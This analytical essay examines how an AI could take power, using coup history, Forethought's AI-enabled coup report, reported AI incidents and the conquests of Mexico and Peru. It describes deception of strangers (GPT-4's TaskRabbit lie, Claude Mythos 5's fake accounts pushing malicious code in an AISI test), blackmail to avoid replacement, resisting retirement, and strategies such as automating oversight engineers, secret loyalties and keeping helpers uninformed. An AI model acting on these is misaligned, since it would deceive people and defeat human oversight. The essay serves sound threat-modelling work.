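About half of all recorded coup attempts succeed. The standard count comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), whose data the pair have kept updating. They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting head of government, and they call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, using data from October 2024, lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt on 29 August 2026 and said that larger updates in the following weeks would substantially revise the data. A few new cases would barely change the success rate, but recoding old ones could.

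The figures also depend on how a coup attempt is defined. Singh found 471 attempts in 50 years, nearly as many as Powell and Thyne's data contain for almost 75. Success rates also vary widely between countries. All 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, while 8 of 12 in Syria succeeded. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, cautions that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with the past. The United States and China, which lead in AI, have had too few recent coup attempts to estimate a success rate for either.

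The 50% figure is a poor estimate of an AI's chances for two other reasons. First, plotters choose when to act, and the data leave out those who gave up or were caught by the police beforehand. Second, nearly all of the plotters started with command of troops or a senior place in the state, and an AI has neither. The figure does show that a small group can overthrow a government with far less than majority support, provided that others stand aside. But a coup counts as successful after seven days in power, while an AI would need to rule for years.

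### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they held nearly every post that should have guaranteed success. They wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have moved power from the central government to the Soviet republics. On 18 August, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup*, five military and state officials went to President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea to press their demands. He refused to cooperate, and they cut him off from the outside world. Tanks entered Moscow the next morning.

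Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, escaped arrest and made the republic's parliament building, the White House, the centre of resistance. Capturing it required the army, the KGB and the Interior Ministry's troops to act together. According to San José State University's account, the plotters postponed the assault from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m., but it never happened because the army and the KGB were each waiting for the other to begin, and the Interior Ministry's troops were waiting for both. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* gives the decisive role to the KGB's elite Alpha unit, which refused to storm the building on 21 August. San José State University places the planned assault a day earlier, but the night of 20–21 August fits other accounts better.

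Singh puts less weight on any one refusal. He argues that the plotters were much stronger than Yeltsin's side throughout, but that Yeltsin's people convinced the public and the army that the coup's leaders were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to believe this too, and they cancelled the attack because they were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey. They had also failed to silence the other side. Independent radio stations kept broadcasting, some from the White House, and people with short-wave sets could hear the BBC and Radio Liberty.

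It is unclear whether the Alpha unit's refusal caused the coup's collapse or only confirmed it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described a military already divided over where its duty was, and the commandos might have attacked if they had expected others to do so. Either way, formal command of the army, the police and the secret service gave the coup's leaders little power once they doubted that anyone below them would act.

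### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Political scientists call this a self-coup, because Yoon already held the top office and was trying to escape its limits. It falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition. In February 2026 a Seoul court found him guilty of rebellion. According to CBS News, the judge found that Yoon had illegally used the soldiers and police to try to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and establish unchecked power for a considerable time.

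Several officials later testified that they had held back. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, said Yoon phoned him shortly before 11 p.m. and told him to help military counterintelligence round people up. Hong heard a list of politicians to arrest and did nothing. After midnight, as lawmakers gathered for a vote, Yoon phoned Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces. Kwak testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, but that he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command said he received a similar order from his superior and told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge leading to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers.

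Many others obeyed, at least in part. Soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to enter the building, and police blocked its gates. But they moved slowly, and most avoided violence. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) describes how lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted to repeal martial law. The vote, at about 1 a.m., was 190 to 0, and the cabinet lifted martial law before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

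Singh's theory explains part of this. South Korean law requires a president to end martial law if the Assembly votes against it. After a vote that the whole country could watch, every soldier knew that the order had lost its legal basis and that his colleagues knew it too. But Hong and Kwak held back before the vote, when the outcome was still uncertain, and Kwak said he had considered the order illegal. Civilians also mattered more than Singh's theory suggests, since there would have been no vote without the crowds and the lawmakers.

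The courts have since made it riskier to obey such orders. Korean Law Demystified's *Former President Yoon Suk-yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026) lists prison sentences of 30 years for the former defence minister, 12 for the national police chief and 3 for the commander of the Assembly's guards. According to Asia Business Daily, the court also held that orders from above did not excuse commanders on the spot who had at least tacitly recognised them as insurrection. Yoon has appealed against his life sentence. If the judgments stand, the threat of prison will give a South Korean officer who receives an order like Kwak's a stronger reason to refuse it and to expect his colleagues to refuse too, but it would have no such effect on a machine.

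### AI workers in place of people who refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, examines what would happen if leaders no longer needed people to carry out their orders. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Such robots do not exist. If they did, a leader could stage a coup without winning over an army, and could respond to a general strike by replacing the strikers. Forethought identifies three risk factors and focuses mostly on human plotters: the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

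One is that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Human staff are loyal only conditionally. In 1973, for example, two senior American officials resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Forethought expects strong pressure for AI systems to obey the law, but gives examples of how that could fail. In one, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict, and some robots follow illegal orders. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition could shrink almost to nothing, because the leader could replace even his closest allies.

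An AI acting for its own ends would benefit if there were no people who might refuse orders. Once machines carry out orders without any soldier or official involved, anyone who gains control of the machines can use them, and that could be an AI the president trusts. Robots truly loyal to the president would still obstruct the AI, unless it could issue orders in the president's name. Forethought also acknowledges that a coup staged with misaligned systems might last only until those systems took power for themselves.

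AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of those successors controlled military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide a harmful aim until a particular signal appears. Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic, easy to discover, and hard to put into a prominent system unnoticed.

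This factor applies most fully to an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI that hid its aims would in effect be secretly loyal to itself. Nobody would need to plant the loyalty, so there would be no conspirators for a colleague to report. But an unintended aim would have to survive training and testing without the deliberate design that a human plotter could give a secret loyalty, at least until AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. An AI would also need its copies, or other systems, to share its aims. Forethought recommends configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A system that did so reliably could expose another AI as well as a human.

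The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. If one company gained a large lead, a few executives or officials could use millions of expert systems while everyone else had weaker ones. Forethought cites an estimated 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a lead of a few months could become enormous. The leaders might also hide how capable their systems were, since in 2025 no law required companies to disclose what they used internally.

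An AI has its abilities without anyone's permission, but it needs computing power and the freedom to use it. If rival companies had equally capable systems, people could use them to monitor and resist the AI. A single project with a long lead would remove much of that protection. Secrecy inside the project would also help the AI, because it would have fewer people to deceive. Executives who kept the best systems to themselves, perhaps to gain power, would also cut themselves off from outsiders who could warn them.

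The human plotters in Forethought's scenarios all already hold positions that let them give orders, as a president can to generals or a chief executive to engineers. An AI has no rank of its own, and Singh's finding about senior officers suggests that this would be a serious handicap wherever the AI still needed people to obey. It would have to act through someone who did have authority, with or without that person's knowledge.

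### Which posts would have to be automated first

The attempts in Moscow and Seoul failed because soldiers and security officials hesitated or refused, not because of a shortage of clerks or factory workers. In Moscow, the army, the KGB and the Interior Ministry's troops waited for one another, and an elite assault unit refused to attack. In Seoul, by their own accounts, a deputy intelligence chief, the head of the special forces and a colonel held back. To prevent such refusals, a plotter would first have to automate the units that can seize a parliament and the officers who pass orders to them. Police and the people who run communications would probably come next. Physical labour such as running power stations matters more afterwards, when a new ruler has to survive strikes.

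Machines would not have to replace all of the soldiers. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The example of the ten officers shows why. Suppose that machines loyal to the two plotters replace any three of the other eight officers, and that everyone knows it. The coup now has five certain supporters. Whichever three were replaced, at least one of the remaining officers will join when five are committed, another when six are, and so on until all ten are in, so the plotters no longer need to bluff. Machines that reliably refused illegal orders would have the opposite effect, because they would keep resisting whatever rumours spread.

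Who would authorise this automation depends on the job. Forethought expects AI companies to automate their own research early, because they have strong commercial reasons to do so and executives have wide freedom over how they run their firms. No parliament would have to approve it. Yet the engineers who lost their jobs would be best placed to notice a hidden aim in the next system. An AI acting for itself might therefore benefit most from replacing these engineers, long before it replaced any soldiers.

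Armed forces are harder to replace with machines. Defence ministries would have to order the machines, legislatures would normally have to fund them, and generals would have to accept them in place of their own troops. All of these people would be giving up some of their own ability to stop a coup. Forethought describes four military routes to a coup: a command structure that favours one person, secret loyalties, hacking, and the rapid building of a private robot army. The first three work only if the military has already deployed autonomous forces on a large scale. The last needs factories and materials that would be difficult to hide. Any of these routes would therefore usually depend on earlier decisions that many people could see and oppose.

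That is some protection, but it assumes people recognise the decision when it comes. Forethought expects competition between militaries to push them to adopt AI quickly, and thinks officials may dismiss warnings about coups as speculative. Each purchase could look like an ordinary upgrade, so a government might remove its soldiers' power to refuse over the course of 20 purchases without ever deciding to.

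Some of Forethought's proposed safeguards would work against both AI and human plotters. Militaries could leave junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through people who might refuse. They could also fit the machines with a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Buying from several suppliers would help less if all built on the same company's model, since every machine could then have the same hidden aim. Training military AI to obey the law would be a strong check on a president who gave illegal orders, but a weaker one on a misaligned AI, which might obey the law only until it had enough machines to stop obeying.

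## How an AI could win human cooperation

An AI that seeks power needs people to do the work of soldiers, engineers and officials until machines can do it. Human cooperation is any work, obedience, alliance or inaction by people that helps an AI gain or keep power, whether or not they know they are helping. Much of it could look unremarkable, and many helpers might be as unaware as a bank clerk who unknowingly processes a criminal's payment.

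The kinds of cooperation differ in what the helper knows and why they help. For most kinds, nobody has measured how many people an AI could reach, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Kind | What the helper knows | What it could deliver | Reach | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work for an unknown client | The task, but not who is behind it | Routine office and physical work | Very wide | Payment records, identity checks, odd requests |
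| Deception | A false story about the task or client | Acts the helper would otherwise refuse | Wide, but usually brief | Anyone who checks the story |
| Persuasion | The argument, and sometimes that an AI is making it | Opinions, votes, tolerance | Millions | Opponents and researchers who see the messages |
| Threats | That refusal will cost them something | Access or silence from a chosen person | Few | Victims who ask for help |
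| Sympathy with the AI | That they are helping an AI, but perhaps not its aims | Advocacy, leaks, resistance to a shutdown | Unknown | Helpers who speak openly |
| Alliance for the helper's own ends | That they are helping an AI, and some of its aims | Authority, money, armed force | Few, but powerful | Rivals, and allies who change sides |

People can move between these kinds. For example, a contractor who discovers that the client is an AI might stay for the money and so become an ally.

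### Strangers who do not know whom they are helping

Paid work is probably the easiest help to get, because people already take jobs online from clients they never meet. In 2023, testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could get a person to help it. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A human tester operated the website for the model, so the test showed only that the model could think of a suitable lie and that one person would believe it.

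An AI could pay people to make deliveries, do repairs and handle paperwork, but money would not buy most of what decided the coups in Moscow and Seoul, because freelancers have no authority to order a battalion to stay in its barracks.

Lies can get people to do things that they would never knowingly do for pay. In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died soon afterwards. Both women said men had hired them for what they believed was a television prank, and prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against them. The women had to believe the story only until the attack, and police arrested them within days. An AI that needed the same people to work for it every day would have to keep deceiving them for much longer, while they learned more about what they were doing.

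### The July 2026 test in Britain

The clearest evidence that an AI will deceive strangers without being told to comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that AI companies use to block hacking, so conditions differed from those of public products. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, made by the company Anthropic, took 17 of them. They came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

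In the worst run, the instructions had wrongly ruled out the intended solution. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 concluded that it could reach the network through a public software project unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code and wrote to the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that an outside developer ran some of the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. Mythos 5 then used another fake account to vouch for the code. The maintainers never accepted it, and the model was still pressing them to do so when it used up its budget and the run ended. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

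Inventing a supporter is like a coup plotter claiming that the army has already joined, but on a smaller scale. The plotter's claim can work on an officer because he has only hours to decide and no way to check it, whereas the maintainer had time and could read the code.

Two teams replayed the run with a simulated internet to see what would have stopped the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and against the rules, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this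 to 3 samples in 25. The model often justified itself by saying that the maintainer was simulated, and every clearly invalid reason the team found supported that convenient conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task.

Anthropic's replays started from an earlier point and gave a more hopeful result. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum builds up. That would explain why AISI's edits, which came late, had so little effect, although the two teams also edited different things.

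Anthropic's first statement, in August, mostly called for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Its blunter October analysis called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted in Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). Anthropic added that it had never seen a model use this kind of social engineering on real people, and that its normal safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also reported that newer models began the attack in at most 13% of replays.

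Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI are less sure that the newer models are safer. They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or less. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers cannot tell whether that is why these models behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

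Mythos 5 was trying to finish an assignment, and nothing suggests that it wanted power. But the incident shows that a current model can decide by itself to invent people and use them to pressure a stranger. The attempt's failure is less reassuring because it depended on an alert maintainer and a suspicious passer-by. AISI's staff noticed only after a general security alarm. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

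### How far chatbots change minds

An AI can also win people over openly, by argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

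In one study, conversations with AI models moved participants' opinions by 9.4 points on average. The best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. If the average shift of 9.4 points faded at the same rate, between three and four points would remain.

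A model's persuasiveness depended mostly on how many checkable claims it made. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling them to use storytelling or moral appeals raised it less or even lowered it. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to have been a by-product, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

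Two of the results are evidence against the fear that a single AI could persuade everyone. Tailoring the argument to a person's views and background added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. The team also made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by choosing the most promising of several replies at each turn. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could use such methods to build highly persuasive systems. If so, an AI trying to win over the public could face opponents with similar tools.

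It may be harder to persuade people about candidates than about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a companion study in Nature in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

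These are large effects for such short conversations, but the researchers paid the participants to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with a machine. Participants also risked nothing by moving a slider, whereas a guard who opens a gate for an AI risks prison. An average shift of ten points on a tax policy is almost no help in predicting whether a particular guard would do it. The weak result for tailoring is some evidence against an AI's ability to persuade a chosen individual, but the experiments tailored arguments using only a short statement and a few personal details, much less than an AI could learn about someone from a year of daily conversation.

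The closest case to the riskier kind is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot himself, and the court heard that he had been psychotic. His case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who is already dangerous, but nobody has shown that one can turn a healthy person, selected for the purpose, into a willing accomplice.

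Persuasion therefore looks better suited to getting people to tolerate an AI's growing power than to recruiting people to act for it. Tolerance could still help the AI a great deal, because coups succeed when most people stand aside. A population that had come to trust an AI's judgement might not object as it took on more authority.

### What threats can and cannot get

An AI could use threats to win cooperation from a person it cannot persuade. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would make such threats by having 16 models from several companies handle email for a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement,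 and no real person was involved, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

It doesn't show whether blackmail would work. A victim has a strong reason to go to the police or an employer, and each further demand gives them another. Secrets also wouldn't be enough to control a large population, because an AI would face the problem Hume described for human rulers: it would need guards who obeyed it for some reason other than fear.

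### Attachment to chatbots

Some people already act on behalf of chatbots without being paid or threatened. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found people who posted on behalf of chatbot personas, the characters that a chatbot adopts over a long conversation. The personas claimed to be sentient, and CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes them as obsessed with a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral". Lopez says they convinced users to promote certain interests, which included bringing out similar personas in other conversations. She considers most cases parasitic but many of them fairly benign, and says that psychosis was the exception.

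These accounts are evidence that the behaviour exists, but they can't show how common it is, because Lopez went looking for them. Readers can't tell from public posts which users were playing a role, or what they did offline. The posts also don't show that any model was pursuing a plan, since a chatbot that tends to continue a mystical conversation in a mystical style could produce much the same text. A later forum post, *Persona Parasitology*, points out that the talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what the idea would predict.

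A reader replying to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* thinks it leaves out the users' own motives. Users who believe that the personas are sentient and in a precarious position may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid, which the reader would call misguided altruism. An AI would benefit from users' help whatever their motives, but altruists might be more useful because they would have their own reasons to continue.

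Better-documented cases involve people with more to lose or more influence. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to find it a lawyer. Google suspended him and later fired him. LaMDA was far weaker than current systems, yet an insider risked his career for it. Because he acted openly, Google could respond at once.

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced a successor. Many users protested, some describing the model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not permanently withdraw it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Users' attachment had delayed the model's retirement by about six months, with no sign that the model had tried to cause this. Most of these users were customers complaining about a product, and they might have felt differently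 about a system that had done serious harm.

### People who would side with an AI knowingly

In a real conflict between an AI and humanity, some people would probably help the AI even if they knew what it was doing, though discussions of AI takeover often treat humanity as one side. People have betrayed their countries for many reasons. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets because he believed in communism, and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold it the names of American agents for money. An AI could attract people with similar motives, and also people who had come to love it or who thought it would govern better than humans do.

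A few people already state such sympathies openly. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* opposes research on alignment and on keeping AI systems correctable, arguing that it would let a company make its systems more "slavelike". The commenter would prefer research on making AI friendly. This moral position doesn't commit anyone to helping with a takeover, but someone who holds it might see a system that escaped its developers as a runaway slave and hesitate to report it.

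The next step in the usual argument is that an AI with a billion users would have a thousand potential allies if one person in a million would knowingly help it. But most of them would have nothing the AI needed. If 10,000 people in the world held posts from which they could give decisive help, the expected number of willing helpers among them would be 0.01 at the same rate. The argument therefore works only if willingness is far more common among people with access. It may be, because staff at AI companies spend more time with these systems than almost anyone and think more about whether they deserve moral concern, as Lemoine did. However, the companies also choose and monitor their staff, which should make willing helpers less common.

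Allies with their own ambitions could matter more than sympathisers. A general who wanted to be president, or a faction losing a civil war, might accept an AI's help without caring about its aims, just as Indigenous peoples joined the Spanish against the Aztecs for their own reasons. Such an ally could supply the authority that an AI lacks, and the ally's followers would not need to know about the AI. If such people choose sides as Singh's officers did, an AI would gain most of its allies only after its victory seemed likely.

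### Why helpers are hard to keep

Every person who knows about a plot can reveal it. Suppose that each human who knowingly helps an AI has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing its plan. Ten helpers would have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year, 100 would have a 37% chance, and 1,000 would have a chance of less than one in 20,000.

The real rate of leaks might be much lower. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed scandals to estimate that each participant had about a four-in-a-million chance per year of revealing a secret. At that rate, 1,000 helpers would have a 96% chance of keeping the secret for ten years. But Grimes counted everyone in the organisations concerned, including many who knew nothing, which lowers his estimate. Some who did know could have gone to prison for talking, whereas a person who reported an AI's plot could expect thanks. People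 who refused to join could also report it. If an AI approached 1,000 people, 50 agreed and only 1% of the other 950 told the authorities, there would be nine or ten reports.

An AI could reduce the danger by telling each helper as little as possible, so that they have less to reveal. But unwitting helpers are also less useful when something goes wrong. A driver who thinks he is delivering ordinary equipment will give it to the police when they ask, and a clerk who thinks she works for a bank will follow the bank's rules. When a takeover required people to break the law or ignore their superiors, the AI would need helpers who knew more.

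People who knowingly help an AI also have different goals from the AI and from each other. Someone who loves a chatbot may want to protect that one persona and not care about the wider plan. A would-be president wants to rule, so he has good reason to keep some means of shutting the AI down, and he may doubt that it will keep its promises once he has served his purpose. A government could also offer a pardon, a reward or protection to anyone who changed sides. An AI would find it easier in some ways than a human conspirator to coordinate its supporters, since it could talk to thousands of them at once, remember every conversation, and avoid giving away secrets by boasting. But people who joined because they expected it to win would still have reason to leave once they began to expect it to lose.

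## Conquest by small forces: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

An AI that tried to take power would probably begin with few human allies and a tiny share of the world's resources. Small groups have conquered much larger societies, as in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used these conquests and Portugal's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean to argue that an AI might also be able to take over without overwhelming power.

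Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from other AI researchers, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, that whoever takes over the world must first have more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, an AI would have to start with the resources of a country like China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. A related argument is that China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human.

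The disagreement affects forecasts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated only a 40% chance that humanity would permanently lose power, even if misaligned AI systems had already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who thinks small forces can win would give a higher figure.

Kokotajlo claims that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the region's power, knows little about the place and quarrels internally. He says its technology and cunning must be better than its opponents', but not by much. He concludes only that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than some people think. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

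### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519. He had about 500 men according to Kokotajlo, or about 450 according to the anthropologist Ross Hassig's *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016). Cortés left a third of them at the coast and marched inland in August with about 300 Spaniards and 250 Indigenous warriors and porters, heading for Tenochtitlan, the Aztec empire's island capital of perhaps 200,000 people.

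Cortés almost failed on the way. In September he ran into the army of Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and was losing. After about three weeks the Spaniards had lost more than 45 men and nearly all their food. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed the whole force by fighting on, but they offered an alliance instead.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November without a fight. He later wrote that he arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, within days and ruled through him for months, and both Hassig and Kokotajlo accept this. The historian Camilla Townsend, in a 2003 article, finds it hard to believe. The Spaniards had one translator and depended on the city for food. Cortés also had a legal motive for claiming that Moctezuma had submitted early, because the Aztecs' later resistance would then count as rebellion against the Spanish king. Townsend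 dates the arrest to April 1520. If she is right, Cortés and his small force were guests for most of that winter and did not yet rule the empire.

In April 1520, Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a Spanish force larger than Cortés's. The governor of Cuba had sent him to arrest Cortés, whose expedition had broken the governor's orders. Cortés hurried to the coast with 266 Spaniards and won, though Hassig credits bribes and treachery more than fighting. Cortés then persuaded most of the beaten men to join him, which brought his force to about 1,300.

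While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado attacked unarmed Aztecs at a religious festival and killed thousands. The city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés came back to find his men under siege, and soon he was trapped with them, almost out of food and gunpowder. They fled at midnight on 30 June. Hassig counts more than 860 Spaniards lost and fewer than 500 who escaped, without any of their cannons. Townsend gives 400 to 600 Spanish dead, along with at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans.

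This defeat would have ended the expedition if the Tlaxcalans had not taken in the survivors. Over the following months, more ships brought men, horses and gunpowder, and Cortés had 13 small warships built for use on the lake. When the siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, he divided the attackers into three armies, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 Indigenous allies. The historian Matthew Restall likewise puts the Spanish share of the attackers at under 1% in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021).

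The siege nearly failed too. In late June the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, about a tenth of those present, and tens of thousands of allies went home. The allies came back in July. By the end the Spaniards had so little gunpowder that they built a catapult, but it failed because it threw its stones straight up. The last emperor, Cuauhtemoc, surrendered on 13 August. Hassig believes that if the fighting had lasted a few more weeks, the Aztecs would almost certainly have turned the war in their favour.

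### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, according to the roll the historian James Lockhart compiled from Spanish records. The empire was much larger than the Aztecs', with perhaps ten million people. An epidemic had swept through it a few years earlier and killed the emperor. Two of his sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won.

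Pizarro sent word that he came in peace, and Atahualpa agreed to meet him in the town of Cajamarca. The Spaniards ambushed him there, killed thousands of his mostly unarmed followers and took him hostage. Inca commanders kept obeying their captive emperor, so Pizarro could collect an enormous ransom and wait for reinforcements. In 1533 he had Atahualpa killed, found allies among the losing side of the civil war, and occupied the capital, Cuzco.

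Pizarro then ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco escaped and raised an army that besieged Cuzco for most of a year. About 200 Spaniards held the city with the help of Indigenous allies. According to Kokotajlo, Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and his followers began to leave. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the mountains, and his successors held out there until 1572.

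The Spaniards were meanwhile fighting one another. Pizarro defeated and executed his former partner, Diego de Almagro, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541. The Spaniards therefore took 40 years to secure the empire, although they had captured the emperor in one afternoon. Jason Dyck's review of eight recent books, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), notes examples of Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Incas were learning from the Spaniards, but they had already lost their ruler and their capital.

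### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to seize the ports that ships had to pass, so that the Portuguese king could control the Indian Ocean's rich trade. Portuguese ships had reached India only in 1498. Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers. His opponents had far more men and, in several battles, more cannons. He took Goa in India, Malacca in what is now Malaysia, and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Local allies were crucial to his success.

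Albuquerque did not secure Hormuz until 1515, two years after the date by which Kokotajlo writes that he had completed the plan. He had forced the port to submit in 1507 but lost control when several of his captains deserted. In January 1510 he was wounded in an attack on Calicut that ended in a rout. He captured Goa that spring, lost it within about three months and retook it in November.

Albuquerque's most important failure came in March 1513, when he attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea. The scaling ladders broke under the weight of his soldiers, the defenders killed or drove back those who had reached the top of the wall, and he gave up. Portugal never closed the Red Sea route, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching Europe that way.

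Albuquerque's record supports a narrower claim than the conquests of Mexico and Peru do. A small force with good ships could hold a few ports and tax the trade passing through them, but it did not govern the millions of people living inland.

### Weapons, horses and ships

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary but not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

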